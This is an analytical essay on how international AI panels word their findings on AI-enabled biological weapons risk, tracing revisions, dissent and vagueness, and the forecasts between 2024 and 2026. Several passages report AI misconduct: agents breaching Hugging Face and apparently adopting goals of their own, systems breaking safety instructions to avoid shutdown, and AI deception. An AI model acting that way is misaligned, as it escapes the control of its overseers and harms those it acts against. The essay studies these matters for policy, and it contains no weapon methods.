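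False unanimity also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the ten dissenters turn out to be right, nobody can look up their reasoning, and the next panel has to start again without it. Readers will also have given the original finding more weight than it deserved, because they thought 40 people agreed with it.

EU law sets a stricter rule for the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on risks in food and animal feed. The authority must publish minority opinions along with its scientific panels' conclusions. In 2016 its panel on genetically modified organisms assessed a maize that combined five genetic modifications, as well as 20 varieties with only some of them. The panel found no safety concern, but one member, Jean-Michel Wal, attached a minority opinion because the applicant had supplied no specific data on those 20 varieties.

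Wal objected to missing data but had not found evidence of harm. The majority thought it could infer the safety of the 20 varieties from what it knew about the separate modifications and the combination of all five. An official can weigh these arguments without knowing much genetics, and can see that the dispute concerns the 20 varieties more than the maize with all five modifications.

The AI panels would need to adapt this rule. A food panel usually judges one product from a file of evidence, while the UN Panel covered topics from farming to cyberattacks in a few months. Maize data is also much less likely to help someone build a weapon than evidence about AI's biological risks.

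Panels could still print the numbers and reasons without the names. In the example at the start of this section, the text might read, "Thirty of 40 members judged that AI gives novices real help with laboratory work. Ten judged that it gives almost none, mainly because written advice is a poor substitute for practice." Colleagues might guess who held the minority view, especially if only one or two members were known to hold it. But the minister would learn the size of the split and its cause, and the panel would not have to reveal which laboratory steps the ten had in mind.

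## Revising the biological wording from one report to the next

In May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), the interim version of the Safety Report, found "no strong evidence" that current AI systems could help people make biological weapons. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI was already lowering the expertise people need. Researchers may have learned something in between, but the two statements also come from different bodies and very different kinds of document.

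Three other texts came out between them. The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) revised parts of it in October 2025, and the second full edition followed in February 2026.

| Text | Central wording on biology | Evidence newly cited | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk" | A few studies of whether AI beats the internet as a source of information | Starting point |
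| First full edition, January 2025 | AI systems "have displayed some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | Experiments comparing an AI system's plans with experts' plans; a company's higher risk rating for its own model | Stronger |
| Key Update, October 2025 | AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons"; evidence "limited and contested" | The virology test; developers' tests of newer models; AI tools that automate research | Stronger about what users might achieve, but set in the near future |
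| Second full edition, February 2026 | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices (analysed above, under the kinds of hedge) | A study that found substantial help on proxy tasks | About level, with more detail |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold"; the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | None attached to the sentence | Stronger, with no figures |

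The last column makes the trend look neater than it is, because the five claims are about different things, and AI could help a great deal with one and hardly at all with another. The 2024 wording is about whether AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. The January 2025 wording is about whether a model can give instructions, and the October wording is about whether a user could develop a weapon with a model's help. The UN Panel's sentence covers deploying a biological agent as well as developing one.

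The baseline also disappeared. The 2024 claim compared people using AI with people using the internet. The January 2025 experiments compared an AI system with human experts who had internet access, which shows how good the system is but not how much it helps anybody. The UN Panel's sentence has no baseline, which makes it much easier to defend. It would be true even if AI lowered the expertise a person needs no more than a good textbook does.

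### What changed between editions

Readers compare editions of a report and draw conclusions about the world from the differences. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, compared the 2025 and 2026 reports and described "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". That may be right, but a panel's wording can change because of new writers, a new scope or a new format as well as new evidence.

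New evidence explains much of the change in wording from May 2024 to January 2025. The interim report had few studies to draw on and called their results mixed. It also said in a footnote that it was uncertain whether statistical significance was a good way to measure a model's risk, so "no clear evidence" of uplift did not mean that uplift had been ruled out. By January, an AI system had sometimes produced better plans than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". But the January 2025 report added that real attempts still required substantial additional resources and expertise.

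The January edition also covered chemical risks, which the interim writers had declined to assess because too little scientific work existed. All 16 interim writers stayed on, and 13 people joined them. Companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the January draft. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next one.

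Members of the Expert Advisory Panel had the right to record dissent, and the only nominee's objection on record is from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. On a page headed "Differing views" at the end of the interim report, he called the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He wasn't complaining about biology in particular. The next edition's passage on biology was more worrying than the one he had read, and its contents list has no page of differing views.

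The change in wording from January to October 2025 is harder to explain because the evidence, the writing team and the format all changed at once. Important new evidence had appeared, including the virology test. Of the 18 people who wrote the Key Update, 11 had not been writers or scientific lead of the January edition. The text also shrank from a nine-page section on biological and chemical attacks to four paragraphs on biological risk.

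It's also debatable how much stronger the October wording is. The January writers had already said that AI systems could give some instructions relevant to weapons. Clare and colleagues went further by writing about users who develop a weapon, but they put this in the near future and noted a significant debate about whether current systems would substantially assist realistic attackers. But in the summary box a few pages earlier, they wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". An official who reads only the box will think that AI is already providing help that, according to the later passage, may arrive soon.

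The February 2026 summary does not use the word "soon", which appeared in the October 2025 forecast about users. Its main sentence on biology closely resembles the October account of why developers had added safeguards, rather than the forecast. The writers never explained whether the forecast had come true or whether they had dropped it.

New evidence and a longer format probably both contributed to these changes. Clare and Prunkl were lead writers for both texts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists writers who did not work on the Key Update, including Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The extra space allowed at least one useful correction. In October, Clare and colleagues credited the virology result to "current language models" in general, but the February text names the model, o3.

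The most important change from February to July 2026 was from describing a possible effect to describing a trend. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quoted the February edition as stating that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers". In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI "is progressively lowering" the expertise threshold. The July claim needs data showing that the threshold is falling.

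New evidence does not explain the firmer verb well. The largest trial to appear in those five months, which had 153 novices, did not show a rising trend.

The Panel's authors weren't all new. Besides Bengio, they include Hoda Heidari, who helped write the interim and January 2025 reports, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for both. The format changed far more, from a section of about seven pages to one bullet point in a list of evidence gaps. The scope changed too, since the Panel left out military uses. The new format probably explains the missing detail, because a bullet point has no room for a sample size or a baseline, but it doesn't explain why "can" became "is", since both words are short.

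The Panel was more cautious elsewhere in the same report. Its executive summary says that advanced technical abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in several fields, including biotechnology. A box on cybersecurity mentions "potential assistance for private actors" in spreading biological threats. The firmest of the three statements is in the list of subjects on which the Panel couldn't draw confident conclusions.

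### Stronger claims and the same hedges

The Safety Report has used the phrase "rule out" from the beginning, but has applied it to different things. In May 2024 the interim report described future threats as hard to rule out. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major immediate risks from o3, a model that OpenAI had announced but not released. By October, OpenAI had been unable to rule out that two models it was releasing could help novices make biological weapons.

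The hedge barely changed in those 17 months, but its subject shifted from hypothetical systems to products that people could use. An official who looked only at the hedges would miss this big increase in concern.

"Mixed" stayed in use even longer. The interim report used it to describe the evidence on uplift in May 2024, and the February 2026 report still did 21 months later. "Limited" also stayed in use from the interim report to the Key Update.

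This is defensible because the two halves of these sentences depend on different kinds of research. Developers can test a new model on a set of questions in days, so evidence about what models know builds up quickly, while trials with people take longer. The interim report pointed out that no existing study had tested whether AI helps malicious actors with practical laboratory work. The trial of 153 novices, which tested something close to this on harmless tasks, came out 21 months later. For most of that period, a panel could honestly report that capabilities had risen and that their effect on people was unclear.

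The evidence behind the word "limited" changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the writers had only a handful of studies, mostly about finding information. In October 2025 they had many more, but said that many of these lacked peer review or independent replication. More trials would have fixed the shortage in 2024, but by 2025 outsiders needed to check the existing work, a difference that matters to a ministry deciding what research to fund.

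A panel that writes "the largest trial had 153 participants" must revise the sentence when someone runs a larger trial, but it can keep the word "limited" indefinitely.

### Ways to update a report

Every report has a date after which the writers stop adding evidence. For the first full edition this was 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. The cutoff for the February 2026 edition was also in December. The UN Panel gives no date, saying only that its report reflects the best evidence available "at the time of publication". Some of its sources date from May 2026, so the gap between cutoff and publication was probably short.

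The January 2025 edition came out eight weeks after its writing ended. In that time, OpenAI released early test results for o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio responded with a two-page chair's note at the front of the report. He wrote that similar advances had previously produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks, and that people should read the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the writing ended.

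A chair's note is quick because one person can write it without reopening the agreed text, but for the same reason it can't change the findings. The January 2025 report uses a dagger to direct readers to the note from some of its key findings, including those on recent capabilities and the evidence dilemma. The finding that mentions biological attacks has no dagger, so a reader who went straight to it would see no sign that the chair had qualified it.

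Key Updates are slower but can reassess a whole subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) is dated 15 October, and its *Second key update* (2025) came out on 25 November. In the foreword to the first, Bengio wrote that he introduced Key Updates because the field moves too fast for a single yearly publication. The second covered safeguards and risk management, including watermarks and companies' safety frameworks, so it was the first that revised the claim about biological weapons.

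The UN Panel's equivalent is the thematic brief. In July the Panel listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biology. The list wasn't meant to be complete, and it also left out the subject of the first brief, a security incident at OpenAI. But unless something makes biology urgent, the Panel's next chance to revise its sentence is probably its "first comprehensive report" (United Nations, 2026), due in 2027.

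### From a result to a panel's report

The virology test results took a little under six months to reach a panel text. The researchers published them in April 2025, and the Key Update of 15 October was the first to include them. Without the Key Update, governments would have had to wait over three months more, until the full edition in February 2026.

The chair's note was much faster, covering the o3 results within eight weeks. But Bengio could report only that the model had done well on general tests and that nobody yet knew what this meant for biological risk. The virology researchers later tested the same model and supplied part of the answer.

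Results from the trial of 153 novices have been slower to reach the panels' reports. The trial came out in February 2026, too late for that month's Safety Report, and the UN Panel's report five months later, in July, gives no figures from it. If the figures first appear in the Panel's 2027 report, planned for May, that will be about 15 months after the trial came out, and the AI models in the trial will be nearly two years old.

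Two cases are far too few to show that alarming results reach governments faster than reassuring ones. Publication dates may explain the difference, since the virology test came out six months before a text that could include it, and the trial came out just after a deadline.

### A brief about something that happened

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, shows what a panel can write when it has an event to describe. The Panel released an advance unedited version on 21 September 2026, within months of the breach that summer.

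According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might follow. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said firmly that all three had come together in the incident, "in a real system, not a laboratory".

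The Panel was more careful about the future. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said its uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It also said that somebody having stopped the agents was no assurance that people could control more capable ones.

In July the Panel had relied mostly on laboratory findings for this subject, such as AI systems that broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some members may have been reluctant to go even that far. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides from May for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, reports Bengio as saying that there was "pushback against what is more hypothetical". The slides suggested that the Panel would mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. This account is second-hand and may describe an early draft, since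 the July report did discuss loss of control. Still, after the reported reluctance in May, the Panel devoted a whole brief to the subject in September.

Besides the event, the format of the documents could explain the firmer wording. A brief on one subject has more room than a bullet point, and a press release may be blunter than the document it announces.

The October 2025 Key Update allows a fairer comparison of the wording on biology and cybersecurity, because the same team covered both in the same short format. The May 2024 interim report had been almost equally mild about the two. It reported no strong evidence on biological weapons and no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. By October 2025, AI companies were reporting that criminals and state-linked groups used their models for hacking. Clare and colleagues therefore wrote that in cybersecurity, test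 performance "is translating into real-world impacts", but that laboratory evaluations might not capture the full complexity of developing a biological weapon.

They could also give a probability for cybersecurity, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had judged it almost certain (95–100%) that AI would make cyber offence more effective by 2027. The biological passage gives no comparable probability.

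Documented events probably allow firmer wording, at least about what has already happened, but their causes can still be open to interpretation. The United Nations announcement gives two interpretations of the Hugging Face breach: that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. These call for very different remedies, and one incident can't show how often either problem will occur.

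Nobody should want a biological attack for the sake of clearer prose. But the Panel could use the brief's structure for biology now, because there are documented facts to put in the first part:

An AI model outscored 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory work. In a trial with 153 novices, too few people finished to show whether AI helped them, or by how much.

The Panel wrote that the extent of the biological risk was "poorly understood" and left officials to decide whether that was reassuring.

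### What a revision note would record

The January 2025 report came closest to explaining its changes. Its executive summary follows each group of risks with a paragraph on developments since the interim report. The paragraph on malicious use says that AI had become better at reasoning and at combining different types of data, which can aid research on pathogens. But it doesn't quote the earlier claim about biology or explain why the report dropped the phrase "no strong evidence". To see how the wording changed, an official would have to compare the two reports line by line.

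A proper revision note would give the old sentence, the new one and the reason for the change. For that edition it might have read:

In May 2024, the panel wrote, "There is no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk." In January 2025, it wrote that recent AI systems "have displayed some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" for known weapons. The panel changed the wording partly because, in new experiments, an AI system sometimes planned better than experts with internet access. It also moved from asking whether AI gives people more help than the internet does, which was still unclear, to describing what AI systems can produce.

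The reason for a change is the hardest part of the note to write, but it is worth including because it makes the writers notice when they have replaced a claim instead of updating it. If new evidence prompted the change, the note should name the study. If the writers only shortened the text or widened its scope, they should say so, so that readers don't mistake an edit for a new finding. If the evidence is secret or would be dangerous to publish, they could still say that it exists and that they can't describe it.

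Sentences that stay the same from one report to the next also need a note. It could be one line, such as "Checked in December 2025 and kept, because no larger trial has been published." Without it, an official who finds "mixed" in two reports 21 months apart can't tell whether the writers looked at the evidence again or copied the word.

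## Testing the wording for vagueness

A critic could say that the panels' wording on biological risks is impossible to prove wrong, doesn't help a government decide what to do, understates the danger, or overstates it. The same vague sentence can seem to understate the danger to one reader and overstate it to another, because they imagine different levels of risk.

Most of the people who developed these arguments were writing about other subjects, such as the tests AI companies run on their models or the reports of climate scientists. The published criticism described so far concerned the two panels' independence, their methods and, in Ciarán Seoighe's case, the tone of a whole report. None of it addressed the sentences on biology in detail, so each argument needs to be checked against them.

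### Claims that nobody can prove wrong

In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, compared the IPCC's old climate projections with later measurements. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) quotes his conclusion that published projections "should not be forgotten but should be rigorously compared with evolving observations". Nobody can test a claim that AI "could" help novices make weapons in this way, because the claim may be true even if no novice ever succeeds.

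Readers can score a probability once they know what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose one panel gives an 80% chance that the next large trial will find that AI at least doubles novices' success, and another panel gives 20%. If the trial finds no such effect, the first panel scores 0.64 and the second 0.04. One result proves little, because unlikely things happen, but after fifty forecasts readers would have a fair idea of how far to trust each panel.

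The vagueness of "could" matters less when the word follows an observation. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for RAND, an American research organisation. The agents managed the initial steps of using specialised biological software, an ability that the researchers say "could lower expertise barriers". Nobody can refute that warning, but another team could check the observation behind it by repeating the test.

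The panels can reasonably reply that their wording may be vague because the evidence is. If the studies are small and disagree with each other, a precise estimate of the danger would misreport them. But the panels should still be specific about the studies themselves, giving each trial's date and number of participants even when its results are inconclusive.

They also reply that the missing detail may be an information hazard. According to the UK government's January 2025 edition of the Safety Report, key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, to prevent misuse. A list of those bottlenecks, for example, would tell novices what to practise. Concerns about information hazards also led the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to leave a biological question out of the main part of its 2022 tournament, according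 to a post that Bridget Williams co-wrote.

This is a strong reason to leave out methods, but a much weaker one to leave out the size of an effect, the baseline or the date. The published results of the trial of 153 novices included all three without giving harmful instructions. A panel could show whatever it still withholds to a few outside experts and publish whether they thought it supported the sentence.

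### A judgement with numbers

The best evidence for the complaint that the wording doesn't help governments choose is in the Safety Report itself. Bengio and colleagues write that governments began the series so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but their section on biology gives no likelihood.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks researchers to pair uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A government that learns that AI raises novices' success by 15 percentage points still needs to know what increase would be unacceptable. The panels have promised not to recommend policy, so they can't easily set that threshold, but they could estimate the uplift for governments to compare with it.

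*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows what such an estimate might look like. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) The Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had a doctorate, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

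| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition attached | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

A health ministry can use these figures. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3%. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 14%. In the last two rows, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year, and the ministry can weigh that against their cost. An official who thinks the experts are too pessimistic can put in a lower number and see whether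 the answer changes.

The estimates have serious weaknesses. The Institute recruited some of the experts at AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, which probably overrepresent people who worry about the subject, although the generalists gave similar answers. The conditional estimates also don't isolate the effect of AI's virology skills. If AI passed a hard virology test by early 2026, it would probably be improving quickly at other things too, and those improvements may account for some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

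The median also doesn't show how much people disagree. The error bars in the Institute's summary show the uncertainty of the median, which can be small even when individual estimates differ widely. A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better idea of the spread. They asked 77 generalist forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so the forecasts don't measure the risk of an attack alone.

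The experts in the 2025 study also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that o3 had done so by April 2025. One of the conditions for the 1.5% estimate had already been met. Yet the median in the later survey, which began after that result, was still 0.3%. Different people answered the two surveys, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that experts can predict how a test result will change their estimates.

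In the later survey, Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices before those results came out, so the forecasters had to face their mistakes.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet alone | Predicted success with AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist forecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
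| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, gave the least accurate estimates. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Someone who had written only that AI "could" help novices would have had no estimate to revise.

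Scoring works much less well for forecasts of the outbreak itself. No outbreak in 2028 would be consistent with both 0.3% and 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an outbreak to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A panel that wants readers to be able to check its judgement should therefore also forecast outcomes that will be known soon. Respondents in the later survey did this when they predicted a median success rate for the AI group of 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

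Bengio and colleagues don't cite the 2025 study in their section on biology, although their pages on AI progress include the Institute's forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The same pages report that specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled generalists gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues were clearly willing to print survey forecasts, but they don't explain why the biological section has none.

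They may have feared false precision. A figure like 0.3% looks like a measurement, but it is the middle of a set of guesses that differ by a factor of 200, about something with no track record. Officials may copy it into a spreadsheet and forget where it came from. This is a good argument against printing the median alone. It is a weaker argument against printing the spread as well:

In a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak on this scale in 2028 was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005% or less, and a quarter at 1% or more.

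Nobody could mistake that for a measurement, and a minister who read it would know that the decision depends on whom to believe.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Panels might prefer vague words because they expect people to distrust a source that gives wide ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do so in five experiments with 5,780 people.

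In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a numerical range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

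The researchers then pooled the four online experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Ranges lowered trust in the figures by 0.15 and verbal warnings by 0.55. Trust in the source hardly changed with ranges (0.03 lower) and fell a little with verbal warnings (0.21 lower). The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the headline figure of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but didn't trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less.

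The results suggest a problem for the AI panels, whose biological passages state uncertainty almost entirely in words. But van der Bles and colleagues tested facts about the past and present, mostly with fairly narrow ranges, and a forecast that runs from 0.005% to 1% might well reduce trust more. Their participants were also members of the public, and a minister's scientific adviser may react differently. Lower trust isn't always bad, because people should trust an uncertain number less than a well-established one.

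### The case that the panels understate the danger

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, December 2025) makes the most direct argument for a stronger warning. It criticises safety assessments of AI models in general, mainly for the belief that tacit knowledge protects us. Brent and McKelvey argue that once somebody can put a skill into words, it is no longer tacit and an AI model can pass it on.

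Brent and McKelvey offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the case of a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who made explosives for a 2011 attack, learning from the internet and solving problems as they came up. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, they consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. For the second, they questioned three AI models from 2024 about a sensitive virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. In the June 2025 preprint *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they had called for better tests but warned that it might already be too late for these to make a real difference.

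If the preprint is right, a panel that writes "could" should write "can already". Bengio and colleagues cite the preprint for narrower points, such as the weakness of filters, but don't report its main conclusion. They do accept part of its argument, saying that AI can supply some tacit knowledge.

They may have had good reason to leave out the rest. Brent and McKelvey checked what the models wrote, but a person may be unable to carry out even accurate instructions. The Norwegian case is a single success, and failed attempts leave fewer records. Because the man had no AI, his case also suggests that a determined person can already learn a lot from the internet, which would leave less for AI to add.

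The trial of 153 novices used newer models than these and found no clear benefit, but it can't refute Brent and McKelvey either, because its participants had only eight weeks and were not obsessed with a cause. The essay from Virginia leaves open whether AI really lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". On the other side, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which the Safety Report also cites, treats tacit knowledge as the main obstacle.

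A more general reason to suspect understatement comes from climate science. Brysse and colleagues propose that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They attribute this to scientific ideals of restraint and objectivity, reinforced by a fear of raising false alarms.

Brysse and colleagues' clearest evidence is about sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, it had no reliable way to model how fast the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it left possible rapid changes out of its projection of a 0.18 to 0.59 metre rise by 2100. Some individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. Brysse and colleagues think the tendency to underestimate may be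 stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone.

Scientists can be criticized for warning of a danger that doesn't appear. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of causing panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

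The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Brysse and colleagues concede that they examined a small share of all climate projections, and several of the reviews they rely on used overlapping data. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than later occurred. A low projection may also come from a model that lacks an important process rather than from timidity. The hypothesis is easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a cautious finding can attribute it to timidity. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, note that some people defend reticence because it protects scientists' credibility.

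The pressures on AI researchers are probably more mixed. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for being too mild. In AI, a researcher can win attention by warning of disaster, and a company can make its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous. Some panel members may prefer dramatic wording, while others may avoid it.

Brysse and colleagues could check the IPCC's sea level projections for bias because the IPCC had published figures that later measurements could contradict. The AI panels' biological passages contain no such forecasts, so nobody can use this method to settle the question for them.

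### The case that they overstate it

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin, Anka Reuel, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the research on how AI might increase biological risk and found that much of it was speculative or used weak methods. They concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan and carry out a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. A US government commission on biotechnology had reached a similar view of chatbots in January 2024.

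Their main objection is that information is only one link in a chain, and they found no detailed model or data showing how better information changes the odds of completing the whole chain. Neither a high test score nor a company's decision to add safeguards shows this. The criticism applies most strongly to the panels' summary sentences, where many readers will take "could not exclude" for a finding.

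The review is now two years old and assessed models from before o3 and the safety tests of 2025. The lack of a proven link between information and harm also doesn't show that no link exists. Bengio and colleagues accept the review's central point and cite it. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor helped to write both the review and the Bengio report, so the sceptics may be one source of the report's caution, though there is no record of who asked for what.

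The survey by Parry and colleagues is a first attempt to link laboratory uplift to outbreak risk, using judgement instead of data. They asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, so even people who take uplift seriously don't seem to think that risk rises in proportion to it.

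Brent and McKelvey and their opponents may each be right about a different step. AI learned to answer hard virology questions years sooner than most experts expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than most forecasters expected. The UN Panel's claim that AI is "lowering the expertise threshold" combines these two results. Giving each result its own sentence would address part of both complaints.

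### Seven questions for any sentence

A reader can test a sentence about biological risk by asking seven questions: who, what task, compared with what, how much, by when, how sure, and who disagrees. The example forecast below uses invented numbers and covers all seven.

> We estimate a 70% chance that, in a trial completed by the end of 2027, novices with AI and the internet will finish a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least 1.5 times as often as novices with the internet alone. Six of our 40 members put the chance below 30%, because they expect a lack of hands-on skill to remain the main obstacle.

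The UN Panel's sentence from July 2026 answers very few.

| Question | UN Panel's sentence | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Non-State actors, with no level of skill given | Novices |
| What task? | Developing or deploying a biological agent | Harmless laboratory tasks |
| Compared with what? | An unspecified earlier time | The internet alone |
| How much? | Not stated | At least 1.5 times the success rate |
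| By when? | Already happening, with no dates | The end of 2027 |
| How sure? | No hedge on the trend; the extent is "poorly understood" | 70% |
| Who disagrees? | Only a disclaimer covering the whole report | Six of 40 members, with their reason |

The invented forecast is about a much safer task than the one in the UN Panel's sentence, and a minister would still have to ask what success at that task means for the risk of an attack. That limitation is acceptable because somebody can check the forecast within a couple of years.

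When a sentence has room for only two of the seven answers, the drafter should usually choose "how much" and "compared with what". The drafter should also know why an answer is missing, since the reason takes only a few words to write and affects what a ministry does next. If nobody has done the study, the ministry would pay for a trial; if the answer would be hazardous, it would ask for a confidential briefing; and if the members couldn't agree, it would hear from both sides.

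A sentence can pass the vagueness test and still be wrong. Forecasters expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI. They had named the people, the tasks, the baseline and the date, so readers could see that the forecast was off by more than 20 percentage points.
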